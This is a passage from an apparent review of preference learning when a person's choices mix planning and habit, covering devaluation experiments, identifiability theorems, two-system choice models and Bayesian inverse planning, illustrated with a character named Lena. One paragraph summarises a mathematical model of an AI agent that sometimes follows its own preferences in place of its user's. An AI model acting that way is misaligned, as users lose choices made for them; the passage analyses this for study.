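where ρ is a character's usual reliance on planning and F, between 0 and 1, rises with stress, depletion and mental load. If Lena had ρ = 0.6, her weight would be 0.6 when she was rested and 0.3 on a day when F was 0.5. She would then choose the worthless lever 50 per cent of the time when rested and 82 per cent on the bad day, though her wants were the same on both. But Bao and colleagues built the system to make simulated characters behave believably. A language model gave each character a selection from a list of 571 everyday habits and decided how strong each one was. A preference learner would have to discover the equivalent facts about a real person.

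A learner may need to track a person's progress toward a goal as well as their past rewards. In *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025), participants collected sets of seven tokens and earned points only for finished sets. They could switch between three kinds of token without losing any. At any time one kind was easiest to get, but when another set was further along, participants tended to stick with the fuller one. This is sometimes sensible, since a nearly finished set may earn points sooner, but they did it more than a planner that aimed to finish a set as soon as possible. A learner that ignored progress might mistake this persistence for a preference for that kind of token.

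A learner that ignores beliefs can misread a person's choices even when no habit is involved. Someone who wrongly thinks the short road home is closed will take the long one, and a learner that assumes accurate beliefs will infer that they like long drives. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) deals with this by assuming that people judge a stretch of a route by the rewards along it plus their own estimate of what will follow. With this model, the learning method recovered the same reward function from two people who shared a goal but chose differently because their beliefs differed.

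The learner also has to know how much the person wants each outcome now. An experimenter can change this on purpose by spoiling a reward, but outside the laboratory it changes with hunger, the weather or a bad review.

Finally, the learner has to decide which number to report. For Lena, the combined lead of A over B is 3, the planned lead is −4 and the stored lead is 6. The combined lead best predicts her next press, while the planned lead describes what she wants given what she knows. In a longer task, the learner might instead report the reward function behind the planned values, because it would carry over to situations with new actions. Which number an app should act on is partly an ethical question, so improving the model's fit isn't enough to answer it.

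### Which data bear on which part

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of behaviour as evidence about one reward function, including demonstrations, comparisons, and pushing a robot away or switching it off. When several valuation systems produce behaviour, different kinds of data also help to estimate different parts of the model.

| Data | What it mainly informs | What it could show in the lever game |
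|---|---|---|
| Choices before and after devaluation | Arbitration weight | Presses of A fall from 95 to 82 per cent |
| Response times | Strength of preference, and any head start from habit | Lena presses A faster than B |
| Choices under time pressure | How the weight shifts | She presses A more when rushed |
| Stated regret | Planned values | She wishes she had pressed B |
| Verbal reports | Beliefs, current wants and goals | She says that A's prize is worthless |

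Choices before and after devaluation give the most direct estimate of the weight on planning. Before the experimenter spoiled the prize, both of Lena's systems valued A at 10, so A's combined value was 6 higher than the alternative's and she chose A 95 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the lead was 3. The planned value of A fell by 10 and the combined lead fell by 3, so the weight on planning is 3/10.

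*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) combined this test with the two-step task. Ninety people recruited online played for gold and silver coins over 200 trials, and each choice cost them a cent. Then they learned that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worth nothing. People who had planned more during the trials were better at avoiding the worthless coins, and a second experiment with 95 people found the same pattern. How strongly past rewards had influenced someone's choices did not predict the result. This suggests that we can learn from the test how much a person plans, but little about how strong their stored values are.

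The method depends on knowing how far the prize's value fell. Suppose Lena still values A's spoiled prize at 6. Her combined lead for A would fall by only 1.2. A learner that assumed a drop of 10 would put her weight on planning at 0.12 and conclude that she acts mostly from habit and wants B, when she still prefers A. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that researchers should check each participant, because a minority can cause a fall in the group's average rating. They also note that someone may keep pressing out of boredom, or because they think collecting more counts as better performance. Gillan and colleagues did check individuals, by giving participants four seconds to grab coins freely. On average, participants took 5.4 of the valuable coins and 0.6 of the worthless ones.

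Time pressure should reduce the influence of planning. If Lena's weight on planning were 0.1 when she was rushed and 0.6 when she had plenty of time, she would press A 92 per cent of the time when rushed and 50 per cent otherwise. If rushing changed nothing else, a learner could tell from this that her planning favours B without knowing either weight. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that shows the effect. One group practised matching four pictures to four keys for 4,000 trials over four days, while another practised for about 40 trials. After the experimenters swapped two of the keys, the heavily trained group gave the old responses more often than the other group when they had to answer quickly, but not when they had more than 600 milliseconds.

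However, this doesn't seem to work for every kind of habit. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same 1,440 training trials over six days. One group then had to learn new responses, and the other had to stop responding for an outcome that had lost its value. In the first group, old responses fell by 28 percentage points between the shortest and longest preparation times. In the second group, responses for the unwanted outcome did not fall with more time, though a small effect in the expected direction appeared after an adjustment for a general tendency to hold back when rushed. A learner that used hurried choices to estimate the weight might therefore get different answers depending on whether the person had to do something new or refrain from something old. Researchers can also make planning harder without a deadline. In *Naturally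 disengaging control to reveal habits*, participants had to keep a plan in mind over several steps, and heavily trained participants responded more habitually.

Response times can show how strongly someone prefers an option, which a single choice can't. People usually take longer when they like the options about equally, and *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* indicates that observers can use this to infer what someone prefers. Modellers often assume that a person chooses once evidence, building up at some rate, reaches a threshold. Choice frequencies depend on the rate multiplied by the threshold, and response times help to separate the two. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, found that adding reaction times made their estimates of planning more reliable.

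Fast choices aren't necessarily habitual, though. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* describes an experimenter testing whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. If the ales in the test happen to be better than the bourbons, people will pick ale quickly, and another experimenter with worse ales could find the opposite. A better sign of habit may be a head start, meaning that the evidence for one option begins closer to the threshold for choosing it. Wagner and colleagues found a head start when a practised sequence matched the participants' goal. In the simplest version of the model, someone with no head start takes equally long on average to choose either lever, however strong the preference, so faster presses of A would suggest that Lena has a head start towards A.

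Regret could help when the learner hasn't been told what the person ought to want. Gillan and colleagues could count a choice as a slip because they had told participants which coins were worthless. An app doesn't know which choices are slips, but it could ask Lena whether she would make the same choice again. If she often says no after pressing A, her planning probably favours B. But her answer would also reflect what she learned after choosing, and people sometimes regret sensible gambles that turned out badly. Using regret to estimate an arbitration weight seems to be untested, so it would first need checking against something like the coin game.

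A learner can use verbal reports to fill in a person's beliefs, current wants and goals. Aenugu and O'Doherty periodically asked their participants which set they were pursuing. Rafei and colleagues asked which outcome went with each picture, and accuracy fell from 93 per cent on the first day to 79 per cent before the final test. Participants who remembered less tended to distinguish less between wanted and unwanted outcomes, so some apparent habits may have been lapses of memory. Eight short questions revealed this more clearly than any number of extra choices would have.

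### What it costs to collect

Ordinary records of choices are plentiful. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences that Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, data that required no extra effort from the travellers. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Response times are almost as easy to collect for any app that already logs taps, although a slow tap may only mean that the user was interrupted.

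Devaluation data costs much more because someone has to make a reward worse. Gillan and colleagues paid participants $2 each plus an average bonus of 53 cents. At that rate, testing a million people would cost about $2.5 million and would measure their planning only in a game with coins. A company could instead wait for prices, recipes or products to change, but it would have to find out how much each person minded. Rafei and colleagues paid £7 an hour plus a bonus for a week of sessions, and 12 of the 42 people they recruited for the devaluation experiment missed at least one training session and had to leave the study. Overtraining may not produce habits at all. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts. Questions about regret or goals cost little, but they interrupt people, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

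It would take less work to measure a few hundred people closely and use the results as the starting assumption about everyone else. Gillan and colleagues did something similar within their own sample, estimating each person's weight together with the spread of weights across the group. There is some evidence that the weight is steady enough for this, at least within one task. Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019), in *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, found little change in 20 people over five training sessions. But the starting assumption would strongly influence the result for anyone whose weight the learner could not measure. If the assumed typical weight were 0.5, the learner would judge Lena indifferent between the levers, and further presses would not correct that judgment.

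## Can the separate systems be recovered from a person's choices?

Suppose Lena's app records only her orders, with no response times, ratings or answers to questions, and she orders lasagne over risotto 70 per cent of the time. The Luce rule explains this with a weight of 7 for lasagne and 3 for risotto, but two systems could produce the same figure in more than one way. Say a deliberate system makes some of the choices and always takes the dish it prefers, while an automatic system makes the rest by the Luce rule. If the deliberate system prefers lasagne and makes 40 per cent of the choices, and the automatic system is indifferent, Lena orders lasagne 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 per cent of the time. If the deliberate system prefers risotto and makes 20 per cent of the choices, and the automatic system takes lasagne in 87.5 per cent of its own choices, she orders lasagne 0.8 × 0.875 = 70 per cent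 of the time.

Any arbitration weight below 0.7 fits her choices if she deliberately prefers lasagne, and any weight below 0.3 fits them if she deliberately prefers risotto. As with the two levers, more of the same choices would not reveal which dish she deliberately prefers, so there would be no basis for the app to recommend one dish over the other. A video platform has similar trouble distinguishing what people like from what they feel compelled to watch.

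A person's values are identifiable if enough data about their choices could, in principle, single out one set of values. One mathematical result implies that even a complete record of someone's behaviour can't separate what they want from how they choose. Another shows how to recover a person's deliberate ranking from their choices among two and three options. Both results are correct, but they make different assumptions about the person.

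### When the learner allows any way of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a planner. The planner, which includes the person's biases, turns the reward function into behaviour. They give the learner the unrealistic advantage of already knowing what the person would do in every situation, then ask which combinations of reward function and planner would produce that behaviour.

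Suppose Lena always orders fruit in the morning and always takes cake at noon. Several explanations fit:

| What Lena wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Fruit | Sensibly, except that she gives in when she can see cake |
| Cake | Sensibly, except that she is too strict with herself when she orders ahead |
| Fruit in the morning, cake at noon | She always gets what she wants |
| Nothing | She does what she does whatever the reward |
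| Cake in the morning, fruit at noon | She always takes what she wants less |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that any behaviour has explanations like the bottom three. Every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because some planner connects the two, even if that planner ignores the reward. Watching Lena in more situations would not help, since the learner already knows what she would do in all of them. This ambiguity is also a practical problem for anyone trying to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which the result falls short of the best possible by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

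Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and prove that it doesn't pick out the right one. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But a few extra lines turn that program into any of the bottom three explanations, so those three are about as short as an explanation can be. To say that Lena always gets what she wants, for example, the extra lines give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that takes the highest reward.

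Choosing the simplest explanation would fail even if the learner had found the true one. If the true reward function is multiplied by −1 and the planner flips the sign back before acting, Lena's behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. The learner therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether she loves fruit or hates it.

The paper also argues that a sensible explanation would be much longer than the unhelpful ones. Experimenters have found, for instance, that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to specify the size of each such bias, and people disagree about which behaviour counts as biased. The claim about length is a conjecture, but the result about flipped signs doesn't depend on it. The proofs assume a reasonable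 programming language, because someone who already knew the true explanation could invent a language in which it is one character long.

People routinely guess what others want, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. In Lena's case, assuming that people usually get what they want when a choice is easy would rule out the explanations that she wants nothing and that she always chooses wrongly. Assuming that people value desserts in themselves, whatever the time of day, would rule out the explanation that she always gets what she wants. Two explanations would remain. Either she wants fruit and gives in to cake, or she wants cake and is too strict with herself in the morning. To decide between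 them, the learner needs a further assumption, such as that choices made in advance express what a person wants better than choices made in front of the cake.

Looking inside the person might help. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If an observer could see that Alice's decision procedure estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were above half, the obvious explanation would be that she wants money. But the observer would have to assume that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning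 represents that chance. The brain evidence for several valuation systems has the same limitation.

No working learner considers every conceivable planner, so the result mostly shows that a learner must start with some assumptions about the planner. How much it can then infer depends on the kind of planner it assumes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people who discount the future hyperbolically. For such people, the value of a reward drops steeply over a short delay and more gently after that, so they may plan to eat fruit but take cake when it is close. They prove that behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to work out what would be best for the person.

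*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies attitudes to risk, which can depend on past winnings. Someone who has just won €1,000 may gamble on getting €150 or nothing, while someone who has won nothing may prefer a safe €50. Even when the learner knows the reward function, observing a person in one environment leaves a range of possible attitudes to risk, some of which predict the wrong behaviour in a new environment. Observing the person in several environments narrows the range. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) gives a more encouraging result for automated investment advisers. A client's spending and investments can reveal both how much the client values money and how much the client discounts the future, under conditions that include the client investing optimally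 and the adviser having the right model of the market.

### What a third option reveals

Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume a particular form for both systems, the one that produced Lena's 70 per cent above. On each occasion the deliberate system, which they call System 2, takes control with probability α and picks the best option on offer by a fixed ranking. Otherwise the automatic System 1 chooses by the Luce rule. The probability of choosing option i from a menu S is

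$$P(i \mid S) = \alpha\,\mathbb{1}(i \text{ is best in } S) + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

where α is the arbitration weight, each w is an option's automatic weight, and the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The automatic weights may reflect how familiar or eye-catching an option is, and they needn't agree with the ranking. This model switches between systems, whereas the weighted sum of planned and stored values blends them.

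If someone's choices follow the two-system model, only one combination of α, ranking and automatic weights fits them, provided the learner has the choice probabilities for every menu of two and every menu of three. (The automatic weights have to add up to 1, since only their ratios matter.) The learner can recover all three from how the odds between two options shift when a third is added. Under the Luce rule alone, the odds never shift. In the two-system model, the new option takes some of the automatic choices from both of the others. If it isn't the best of the three, the better of the original two keeps its full bonus of α, so its odds against the other rise. If the new option is the best, it takes the bonus, and those odds fall. Each of the six possible rankings of three options produces its own pattern of rises and falls.

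Their example, with dishes in place of letters, has four options. Lena chooses fish 40 per cent of the time whether the alternative is pasta, pizza or a burger. She chooses pasta over pizza, pasta over a burger, and pizza over a burger 60 per cent of the time each. Given fish, pasta and pizza together, she chooses fish 11 times out of 35 and each of the others 12 times. The proportions are the same for fish, pizza and a burger. She chooses fish least often in every menu that includes it, so anyone going by frequencies would conclude that she likes it least.

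The odds suggest otherwise:

| Odds | With two dishes | With fish, pasta and pizza | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish against pasta | 0.67 | 0.92 | Up |
| Pasta against pizza | 1.50 | 1.00 | Down |
| Pizza against fish | 1.50 | 1.09 | Down |

Only the ranking of fish first, pasta second and pizza third produces this pattern, and the same calculation with fish, pizza and a burger puts the burger last. When fish is on the menu, only the automatic system picks pasta or pizza. Lena orders the two equally often, so their automatic weights must be equal. With only pasta and pizza on offer, the automatic system therefore picks pizza half the time. Lena orders pizza 40 per cent of the time, so the automatic system must make 80 per cent of her choices, and α is 0.2. The automatic weights are 0.1 for fish and 0.3 for each of the other dishes.

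So Lena would choose fish on reflection, although it has little automatic pull. The model also predicts that if all four dishes are on the menu, fish will become her most frequent order for the first time, at 28 per cent against 24 per cent for each of the others. This is because her automatic choices spread over more dishes while fish keeps its 20 per cent from reflective choices.

The triples are essential because the six pairs of dishes would fit equally well if Lena ranked pasta first and fish last, with equal automatic weights for all four dishes and the same α of 0.2. She would then choose pasta from the menu of fish, pasta and pizza 47 per cent of the time instead of 34. About 100 orders from that menu would usually be enough to tell the two explanations apart, because the standard error would be about 5 percentage points.

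The model also makes testable predictions. For example, adding an option must reduce the share of every other option, so the basic model can't produce the decoy effect from the laptop example.

### How well does the model fit?

Masatlioglu and Vu tested the model on data from Roelofsma and Read (2000). *Intransitive intertemporal choice* reports an experiment in which 88 people chose between each pair of four payments: 7 Dutch guilders after one week, 8 after two weeks, 9 after four and 10 after seven. The table shows the percentage who chose the earlier payment, with the predictions of three fitted models. Logit is the Luce rule with exponential weights. The order-dependent Luce model is a variant in which an option's appeal depends on its position in the order people look at the menu.

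| Payments (guilders) | People | Two systems | Order-dependent Luce | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 68 | 63 | 68 | 51 |
| 7 or 9 | 59 | 63 | 64 | 63 |
| 7 or 10 | 60 | 63 | 55 | 73 |
| 8 or 9 | 83 | 79 | 80 | 62 |
| 8 or 10 | 68 | 73 | 73 | 72 |
| 9 or 10 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 62 |

The two-system model's prediction for each figure is off by 3 to 5 percentage points. Masatlioglu and Vu report an adjusted R² of 0.95 for this model, which has four parameters. Adjusted R² measures how much of the variation a model explains, with a penalty for each free parameter. Logit scored 0.45 with three parameters. Covariance probit, which uses Gaussian noise that can be correlated across options, scored 0.89 with eight parameters, more than the number of percentages it was fitting. On another measure of fit, based on how likely each model makes the observed choices, the two-system model and covariance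 probit both scored 0.14.

This is good evidence against plain logit but weak evidence for two systems, because the order-dependent model, which has five parameters and no deliberate system, makes predictions that are slightly closer to the data overall. Its reported adjusted R² is only 0.81, but Masatlioglu and Vu took that number from an earlier paper, which probably calculated it differently.

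They also assumed the deliberate ranking instead of inferring it. They put the earliest payment first and the latest last, because people generally want money sooner and because this was the most common pattern of answers. Only 18 per cent of participants gave all six answers that the ranking implies, though no other pattern accounted for more than 9 per cent. Four options allow 24 possible rankings, and the choice among them isn't counted as a parameter. The experiment also included only pairs of options, so it could not test the model's most distinctive prediction, which is about what happens to the odds when a third option is added.

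The fitted parameters don't look much like deliberation and impulse either. The deliberate system prefers 7 guilders in one week to 10 guilders in seven weeks, while the automatic system would pick the 10 guilders 99 per cent of the time. Usually, people are thought to need deliberation to resist a quick reward. A person who discounted money at a constant rate would prefer 7 guilders next week to 8 the week after only if money lost at least an eighth of its value with each week of delay. At that rate, 1,000 guilders a year from now would be worth less than one guilder today. Perhaps the participants didn't think one guilder was worth waiting for. But "deliberate" in this model means only that the system is the consistent one, and a habit of always taking the earlier reward would also be consistent.

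Roelofsma and Read explained the inconsistent answers with a single rule that doesn't require a second system. They proposed that people choose the larger amount if the difference is big enough to matter, and otherwise take the earlier payment. Most people in their experiment took the earlier payment when the amounts differed by one guilder, and fewer usually did so when the difference was larger.

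Pooling the answers of 88 people creates another difficulty, because a fitted α of 0.625 could describe individuals who switch between systems or a mix of different kinds of people. About 11 per cent would always have taken the earlier payment if everyone had switched independently from one question to the next, compared with at least 62.5 per cent if that share of participants had always followed the ranking. The actual share was 18 per cent, which is much closer to the share expected from switching, though the excess over 11 per cent suggests that people also differed from one another.

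Two later papers give reasons to be careful with pooled data of this kind. Scholten (2017), in *Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference*, points out that in earlier work on inconsistent choices over time, people made each choice only once and researchers often combined their answers. Regenwetter, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice*, analysed 61 people's choices separately. They found no systematic intransitivity and warned that a model of the typical decision maker may describe almost no actual person. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that a mixture of people who each follow their model can come as close as one likes to any random utility model, the broad class in which people always maximize a utility that varies from one occasion to the next. A good fit to pooled choices is therefore weak evidence about the systems inside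 any one person.

The two-system model was also fitted to four more data sets, some of which included larger menus. It had the highest adjusted R² on two and tied with covariance probit on a third. On the fourth, it scored 0.95 with 9 parameters, while covariance probit scored 0.98 with 43. One of the data sets recorded female túngara frogs choosing mates. The two-system model fitted the frogs' choices better than any competitor, which suggests that its success doesn't depend on anything like deliberate reasoning.

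### Why the two results don't conflict

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, whereas Masatlioglu and Vu allow only planners in which one system never makes a mistake, the other follows the Luce rule, and the arbitration weight is the same for every menu. Within this much smaller set, only one explanation fits a person's choices. The result is only as reliable as these restrictions.

Some variation in the arbitration weight does not interfere with recovering the systems. If Lena deliberates 60 per cent of the time on rested days and 30 per cent on tired days, and half her days are tired, her orders look exactly like those of someone with a constant weight of 0.45. This holds as long as her tiredness is unrelated to the menu and changes only how often she deliberates.

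The separate systems become harder to recover when the menu affects how much a person deliberates. As Masatlioglu and Vu note, people may rely more on intuition when a menu is long or its options are hard to tell apart. Suppose that on reflection Lena ranks lasagne above risotto and risotto above stew, and that all three have equal automatic weights. When she chooses between two dishes, she deliberates 40 per cent of the time and takes the better one 70 per cent of the time. When she chooses among all three, she deliberates 10 per cent of the time, and takes lasagne 40 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent each.

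The odds of stew against lasagne rise from 0.43 to 0.75 when risotto joins the menu, while the odds of lasagne against risotto and of risotto against stew fall. A learner that assumes a constant weight would infer that Lena ranks stew first, then lasagne, then risotto. A constant weight of 0.3, with automatic weights of 4 for lasagne, 3 for risotto and almost nothing for stew, reproduces all her choices nearly perfectly. The learner would have no evidence that its model was wrong, and it would recommend the dish she wants least.

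If the arbitration weight can differ freely from one menu to the next, the model can fit almost any pattern of choices. Masatlioglu and Vu show that, with three options, it can reproduce any set of positive choice probabilities except those that follow the Luce rule exactly. In one of their examples, a person chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each 75 per cent of the time, and chooses each option equally often when all three are available. Three rankings fit these choices, and there is no pair of options that all three order the same way.

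They suggest two ways to recover the ranking anyway. The learner could assume that both systems rank the options in the same order, but this rules out the conflict that the model was meant to reveal. Or it could find out from some other source which option is best overall. It could then work out the ranking of the others from how the odds shift, though generally not the weights. In Lena's case, it could ask her for her favourite dish.

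Assuming that the deliberate system never makes a mistake also lets the learner identify which system is which. If both systems follow the Luce rule, the learner can no longer do this. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, works out the mathematics for an AI agent that sometimes follows its user's preferences and sometimes its own. An agent that follows the user 30 per cent of the time has exactly the same choice probabilities as one that follows the user 70 per cent of the time, if the user's and agent's preferences are swapped. With at least four options and menus of different sizes, an observer can almost always recover both sets of preferences, but cannot tell which set is the user's. For a person with two noisy systems, the learner would likewise find two sets of weights without knowing which belongs to the deliberate system.

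Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is generically identifiable from pairs alone if there are at least five options. Five options give ten pairs, and the mixture has nine unknowns, which are four ratios of weights for each system and the share of choices that each one makes. With four options there are six pairs and seven unknowns. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that generic identifiability allows exceptions if they make up a vanishingly small part of all possible cases, while strict identifiability allows none apart from exchanging the systems' labels. The proof assumes that the learner knows every choice probability exactly, and Zhang and colleagues do not address how many choices it would take to estimate the probabilities well enough.

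Observing one of the two systems on its own would solve the problem of labels. Suleymanov proves that an observer who also has the user's own choices can recover everything, provided the agent's choices as a whole don't fit a single Luce rule. A learner could try something similar by treating Lena's rushed choices as coming from her automatic system, though the time-pressure experiments gave mixed results.

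Even if every restriction holds, we still have to assume what the recovered ranking means. Armstrong and Mindermann's flipped explanation applies here too. A deliberate system that ranks fish first and always picks its favourite dish makes the same choices as one that has the reverse ranking and always picks its least favourite. Masatlioglu and Vu rule out the second version by defining the deliberate system as one that picks the best option, which is a very reasonable normative assumption.

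Other readings are harder to dismiss. Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula describes someone who has seen a recommended ranking, follows it with probability α and otherwise chooses by the Luce rule. Fish would then be at the top of the ranking because the canteen recommends it, and Lena's own tastes would be the Luce weights, which put fish last. Her orders would be the same either way, so the app would have to ask her whether she had been following a recommendation.

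## Which learners have been built on a psychological model of choice?

Most preference learners assume a single utility function plus noise. A few research groups instead model choice as an explicit psychological process, such as giving in to temptation or applying a rule of thumb. Their learners work backwards through that process to infer what the person values.

### Planning with false beliefs and temptation

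*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) set the pattern for learners built on a psychological model of choice. It deals with people such as the smoker who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that treats each cigarette as evidence of a preference for smoking may predict the next one well and still miss what the smoker values. The paper's learner allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting of the future, which leads people to abandon their own plans.

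In the model, a reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how strongly delay reduces it. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting now and unpleasant afterwards.

Suppose k = 1 and Lena is walking to lunch. Donuts give her 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, for a total of 2. A vegetarian café gives her 6 on arrival and 6 a step later, for a total of 12. One donut shop is two steps away. The café is five steps away in another direction, and the road to it passes an identical donut shop after three steps. When she sets out, the nearer donut shop is worth 10/3 − 8/4 = 1.33 and the café is worth 6/6 + 6/7 = 1.86, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second donut shop, the donuts are worth 10 − 8/2 = 6, while the café, still two steps away, is worth 6/3 + 6/4 = 3.5, so she goes in for donuts.

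Evans and colleagues call her a naive planner because she didn't foresee that she would change her mind. A sophisticated planner does, so she knows the direct road would end at the second donut shop, which is worth only 0.9 when she sets out. If a detour reaches the café in seven steps, it is worth 6/8 + 6/9 = 1.42, so she takes the detour.

The learner applies Bayes' rule to a large set of possible people, who differ in their utilities, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, their discount rate, their amount of random error, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. It calculates how likely each person would be to take the observed path. Evans and colleagues limited each unknown quantity to a grid of values and checked every combination. This is exact, but the amount of computation grows quickly. Ten values for each of five unknowns already make 100,000 possible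 people.

A single walk can show roughly how much Lena values the café. Suppose that we know her discount rate and how she feels about donuts, that she makes no random errors, and that the café gives her the same utility s on arrival and a step later. If s were below about 4.3, she would have gone to the nearer donut shop. If it were above about 10.3, she would have walked past the second one. The café must therefore be worth between 8.6 and 20.6 in total, far more than the donuts she ate. From the same kind of walk, the learner similarly inferred that the walker either chose very randomly or was naive and valued the café more than the donuts, but not by too much.

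### How its inferences compare with people's

Evans and colleagues couldn't observe people's true preferences, so they checked whether people draw conclusions similar to the learner's from the same stories. In their first experiment, 120 people saw a character go to the café twice, then either turn into the donut shop or take the long way round. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest when the character turned into the donut shop, and avoiding temptation scored highest when the character took the long way. Explanations such as wanting variety or liking a long walk scored lower. The ratings support the choice of psychological process but don't test the learner's numerical estimates.

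In the second experiment, 71 people each saw one of the two walks without any history and wrote their own explanations. The character might now have false beliefs. For example, someone who took the long way round might not have known that the noodle shop they were heading for was closed. The learner and the participants agreed on the three most plausible types of explanation for each walk. Both rated temptation below false beliefs and simple preferences. This makes sense for the learner because temptation produces these walks only if the utilities lie in a narrow range, as in Lena's case.

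The third experiment is the most relevant to preference learning. Fifty people saw a character choose donuts twice and the café once, by the long route. The learner assigned a 59 per cent probability to the character preferring the café, and 54 per cent of participants agreed. A version of the learner that didn't model time inconsistency inferred that the character preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise. The margin of error on the 54 per cent was 7 points, so participants may have been evenly split. The result shows that people don't simply count choices, but it is much weaker evidence that they reliably account for temptation.

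Human judgment is also a questionable benchmark, particularly for habits. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 people a map on which someone took the same route home from work either twice or eight times before a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94 per cent expected the commuter to take the shortcut, compared with 86 per cent of those who had seen eight. Participants allowed for habit, but probably not enough. Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available.

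In a follow-up, Gershman and colleagues told 51 people that a commuter might form a habit and asked how likely he was to take the shortcut after between 5 and 100 days. Their estimates of the chance that he would stick to his old route levelled off at about half. A learner designed to match human judgments would probably share this reluctance to attribute choices to habit, and so mistake some habits for preferences. Evans and colleagues themselves said that finding a standard other than human judgments was a priority.

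Their model also has only one utility function and one planner, so it doesn't include separate valuation systems. It explains Lena's stop at the donut shop by how soon she could eat the donuts, whereas a Pavlovian account would explain it by their sight or smell. If the shop covered its window and Lena knew it was still open, discounting would draw her in as strongly as before, but a Pavlovian pull should weaken.

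Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues later made this kind of inference faster in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). They modelled people who plan a little, act, and then plan again. Their method extends its guesses about a person's plan with each new action instead of starting over. It can infer a goal even when the person fails or backtracks, and it outperformed standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning methods. The modelled planners make mistakes because they stop searching too soon, not because of habit.

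### Rules of thumb

A learner can also replace noisy maximizing with the shortcuts people use to compare options. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studies decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney. In earlier interviews, people had described rules such as considering only whether a patient has any dependents, rather than how many, or counting how many facts favour each patient.

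One learner models how a person chooses between patients in two stages. First, an editing rule converts each fact about a patient into a score. The rule may ignore the fact, apply a threshold or give less weight to each additional unit. A second rule then combines the scores and picks a patient. The editing rule for one fact can depend on another fact, so years of life gained might matter only for patients without dependents.

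Cousins and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose decision rules they had written. One rule gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents, and a point to any patient who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise to the difference between the two patients' scores. Suppose patient A has two dependents, would gain ten years and has waited three, while patient B has one dependent, would gain eight years and has waited seven. Each gets two points, so they are equally likely to be chosen. If B had waited only five years, A would be chosen 84 per cent of the time. A model that gave weight to every extra dependent and every extra year would get such cases wrong.

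The real data came from 55 people in two studies, who judged 60 pairs of patients a day over ten days. On average, each person gave more than 300 usable judgments. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person, so disagreement between people could not be mistaken for conflict within one person. They trained each model on 70 per cent of the judgments and tested it on the rest. The table shows the average percentage of choices that the main models predicted correctly.

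| Model | Study One (15 people) | Study Two (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage rules | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Additive curves, one per fact | 87 | 84 | 88 |
| Small neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |
| Bradley-Terry with neural-network scores | 90 | 78 | 77 |
| Drift diffusion (also uses response times) | 89 | 88 | – |

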